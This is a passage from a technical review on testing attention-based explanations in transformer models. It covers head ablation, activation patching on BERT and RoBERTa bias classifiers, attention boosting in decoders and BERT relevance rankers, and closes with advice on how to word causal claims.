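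A claim that the prediction needs a specialised head also requires a comparison with other heads, because removing any head may do damage. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares removing the most specialised heads with removing the same number of random heads, drawn five times. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared heads that help with ambiguous words with baseline heads. In a language model with 14 million parameters, removing the specialised heads reduced the model's ability to tell meanings apart more than removing baseline heads did. In a model with 410 million parameters, the difference was clear in the first twelve layers but had disappeared by the last layers, probably because several heads had overlapping functions.

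### Activation patching

Removing a head leaves the network in a state that normal texts might never produce. Activation patching avoids some of this by replacing a head's output with its output for another text. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a 0.90 probability of being biased, and 0.40 when its loaded words are masked. If patching one head's output from the original sentence into the masked run raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.55, that head has recovered 0.15 of the 0.50 drop.

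Chen and colleagues used the method on the BERT and RoBERTa models that they had trained to detect biased news sentences:

1. They masked the words that experts had marked as biased, which gave each original sentence a masked copy.
2. They ran both versions through the model and saved the output of every head.
3. They ran the masked copy again with one head's output replaced by the saved output from the original, and recorded how far the predicted probability of bias moved.
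4. They repeated this for all heads and ranked them by the size of the average effect.
5. They restored the top 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 30 heads together in the masked copies. As a reverse test, they ran the original sentences with those heads' outputs taken from the masked copies.

To measure the effect of a whole group of heads, they used the gap Δ*P* between the average predicted probability for biased sentences and for unbiased ones:

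$$\text{retention} = \frac{\Delta P_{\text{restored}}}{|\Delta P_{\text{full}}|} \qquad \text{rescue} = \Delta P_{\text{restored}} - \Delta P_{\text{removed}}$$

Retention is the share of the full model's gap that appears when only the chosen heads have their original outputs. Rescue is positive when restoring the chosen heads makes the gap larger than it is without them.

In BERT-base with standard training, no small group of heads accounted for the prediction. Restoring one head gave a retention of 18%, ten gave 29%, twenty gave 45%, and thirty, about a fifth of the model's heads, gave 57%. Rescue became positive only at thirty heads.

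The table gives the results for 30 heads in all eight models. "Gap left" is the share of the gap that remained in the reverse test. The last column shows the highest agreement with the experts' words among the three attention-based maps. An agreement of 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Training | Full gap | Retention | Gap left | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Standard | 0.306 | 57% | 27% | 0.583 |
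| | With rationales | 0.120 | 57% | 25% | 0.566 |
| BERT-large | Standard | 0.016 | 92% | 98% | 0.621 |
| | With rationales | 0.063 | 41% | 32% | 0.535 |
| RoBERTa-base | Standard | 0.126 | 29% | 1% | 0.687 |
| | With rationales | 0.087 | 49% | −4% | 0.674 |
| RoBERTa-large | Standard | 0.047 | 7% | −33% | 0.620 |
| | With rationales | 0.071 | 3% | 53% | 0.661 |

RoBERTa-base with standard training shows why both tests are useful. Removing the original outputs of 30 heads eliminated nearly the whole gap, so the prediction depended on those heads. But restoring the same outputs recovered only 29% of the gap, so the heads were far from sufficient.

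Chen and colleagues found no consistent relation between agreement with the experts and retention. The rank correlation between the last column and retention is about −0.3, but eight models are too few to distinguish that from zero. RoBERTa-base had the map closest to the experts' choices and a retention of 29%, while BERT-base had a retention of 57% and a map only slightly better than chance. A map that matches the experts' choices is therefore not evidence that a small group of heads produces the prediction.

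The experiment's design limits what the percentages mean. Chen and colleagues measured the effects with a separate linear classifier trained on the final [CLS] vectors, rather than with the models' own classification layers. In BERT-large with standard training, this classifier separated the two classes by only 1.6 percentage points, although the model itself classified sentences well, so the model's 92% retention is a share of a very small difference. Thirty heads are 21% of the heads in a base model but only 8% of those in a large one, which makes the large models look harder to explain.

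The results don't include random groups of heads, or masked sentences with no head restored. The lack of the second comparison probably matters for BERT-base. Its top head had a retention of 18%, but removing that head's original output lowered the gap by less than half a per cent. Most of the 18% may therefore have come from the unmasked words, which can also reveal bias.

Patching also doesn't test an attention map directly, because masking a word changes a head's value vectors as well as its weights. A researcher could test the weights alone by restoring the original attention matrix while keeping the masked copy's value vectors.

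### More attention, same behaviour

A more direct approach is to increase attention to certain tokens and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) did this in four decoders to test their idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model keep track of earlier text. They added a constant to the attention score of each of these tokens just before the softmax.

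The strongest setting raised the average weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B. These percentages are relative to a small starting weight, not shares of total attention. Predictions in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones, with almost no net effect. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse.

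Adding a comma at a clause boundary did less damage to GPT-2's predictions than adding a random word. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through the information their vectors collect, and that average attention mostly describes processing rather than causing it. The conclusion is plausible, but their evidence is limited. They confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The LLaMA results come from two seeds each. They also inserted the random words at random places, so position may explain part of the comma's advantage.

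One of Dangal and Shakya's arguments supports the opposite conclusion. Attention to distant tokens fell more steeply in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and OPT was better at retrieving a fact from 80 tokens back (84.0% against 58.5%). If losing attention harms retrieval, OPT should do better because it lost less, yet they describe this result as the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict.

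None of these models belongs to the BERT family, and the experiment raised attention to function words, not to words like "dull". A similar test on a BERT classifier would be easy to run and more informative about attention maps.

### Where relevance travels in BERT rankers

Vast and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of how a BERT-type model works. They studied three cross-encoders, which read a search query and a document together and score the document's relevance. They combined attention patterns with gradient-based scores for individual components, removal tests, and a method that estimates how little information the model needs to keep its prediction.

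Heads that match words between the query and the document were among the most important components. In early and middle layers they match occurrences of the same token, and in the last layers they match tokens with related meanings in context. This fits Kovaleva and colleagues' finding for sentence pairs. Attention here carries out a recognisable step of the task.

Information about relevance first collects in the query tokens and reaches [CLS] only in the last few layers, which is still a problem for the usual attention map. A last-layer [CLS] map could therefore highlight the query even when a phrase in the document determined the score. An average over all layers would include many in which [CLS] receives hardly any information about relevance.

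The three models also differed in how [CLS] accumulates this information, and the smallest seemed to rely on signs that a document was irrelevant. An attention map cannot show that difference. Vast and colleagues list ease of use as an advantage of attention patterns, but note that the results "need further interpretation", so they checked them against other methods. Their models compare two texts, so a classifier of single reviews may work differently.

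### How to word a claim

Someone reporting on a classifier can match each sentence to the test behind it. The figures for film reviews in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | "In the last layer, averaged over heads, [CLS] gave 'dull' the largest weight of any word." | "The model chose 'negative' because of 'dull'." |
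| Replacing a word | "Replacing 'dull' with five neutral words lowered the probability of 'negative' from 0.96 to 0.60 on average." | "The model understood that the reviewer was bored." |
| Disabling heads | "Disabling these ten heads cost 6 points of accuracy on these reviews; disabling ten random heads cost 1." | "These heads detect sentiment." |
| Activation patching | "Restoring these 30 heads recovered 57% of the gap between the classes." | "These 30 heads are how the model recognises bias." |

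In practice this takes four steps:

1. Describe the map as a measurement and state its recipe. Verbs such as "focused on" or "considered" suggest more than a weight can show, and "received weight from" is accurate.
2. Decide whether the claim is about a word, a head or the weights themselves, and change that part of the system. Replacing "dull" tests the word, and giving a head equal weights tests its attention pattern.
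3. Report the control and the scope along with the effect. A result for one review doesn't extend to all reviews, and a result from a substitute classifier doesn't automatically apply to the original.
4. Use "because" only for what the intervention changed. If replacing "dull" lowered the probability, the prediction depended partly on "dull", whatever the map highlighted.

An intervention provides causal evidence, but it doesn't show how the model combined the words. Someone who claims that a classifier reverses the meaning of "dull" after "not" should predict its answers to new sentences, such as "not a clever film" and "dull, but not for long", before running the model on them. Correct predictions would support the claim, although a model that had memorised many common phrases might give the same answers.

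Neither an attention map nor an intervention shows that a mechanism is the only one at work. Chen and colleagues warn against treating their groups of heads as the only mechanism or the complete one. A similar distinction, between "an" explanation and "the" explanation, came up in the 2019 dispute.
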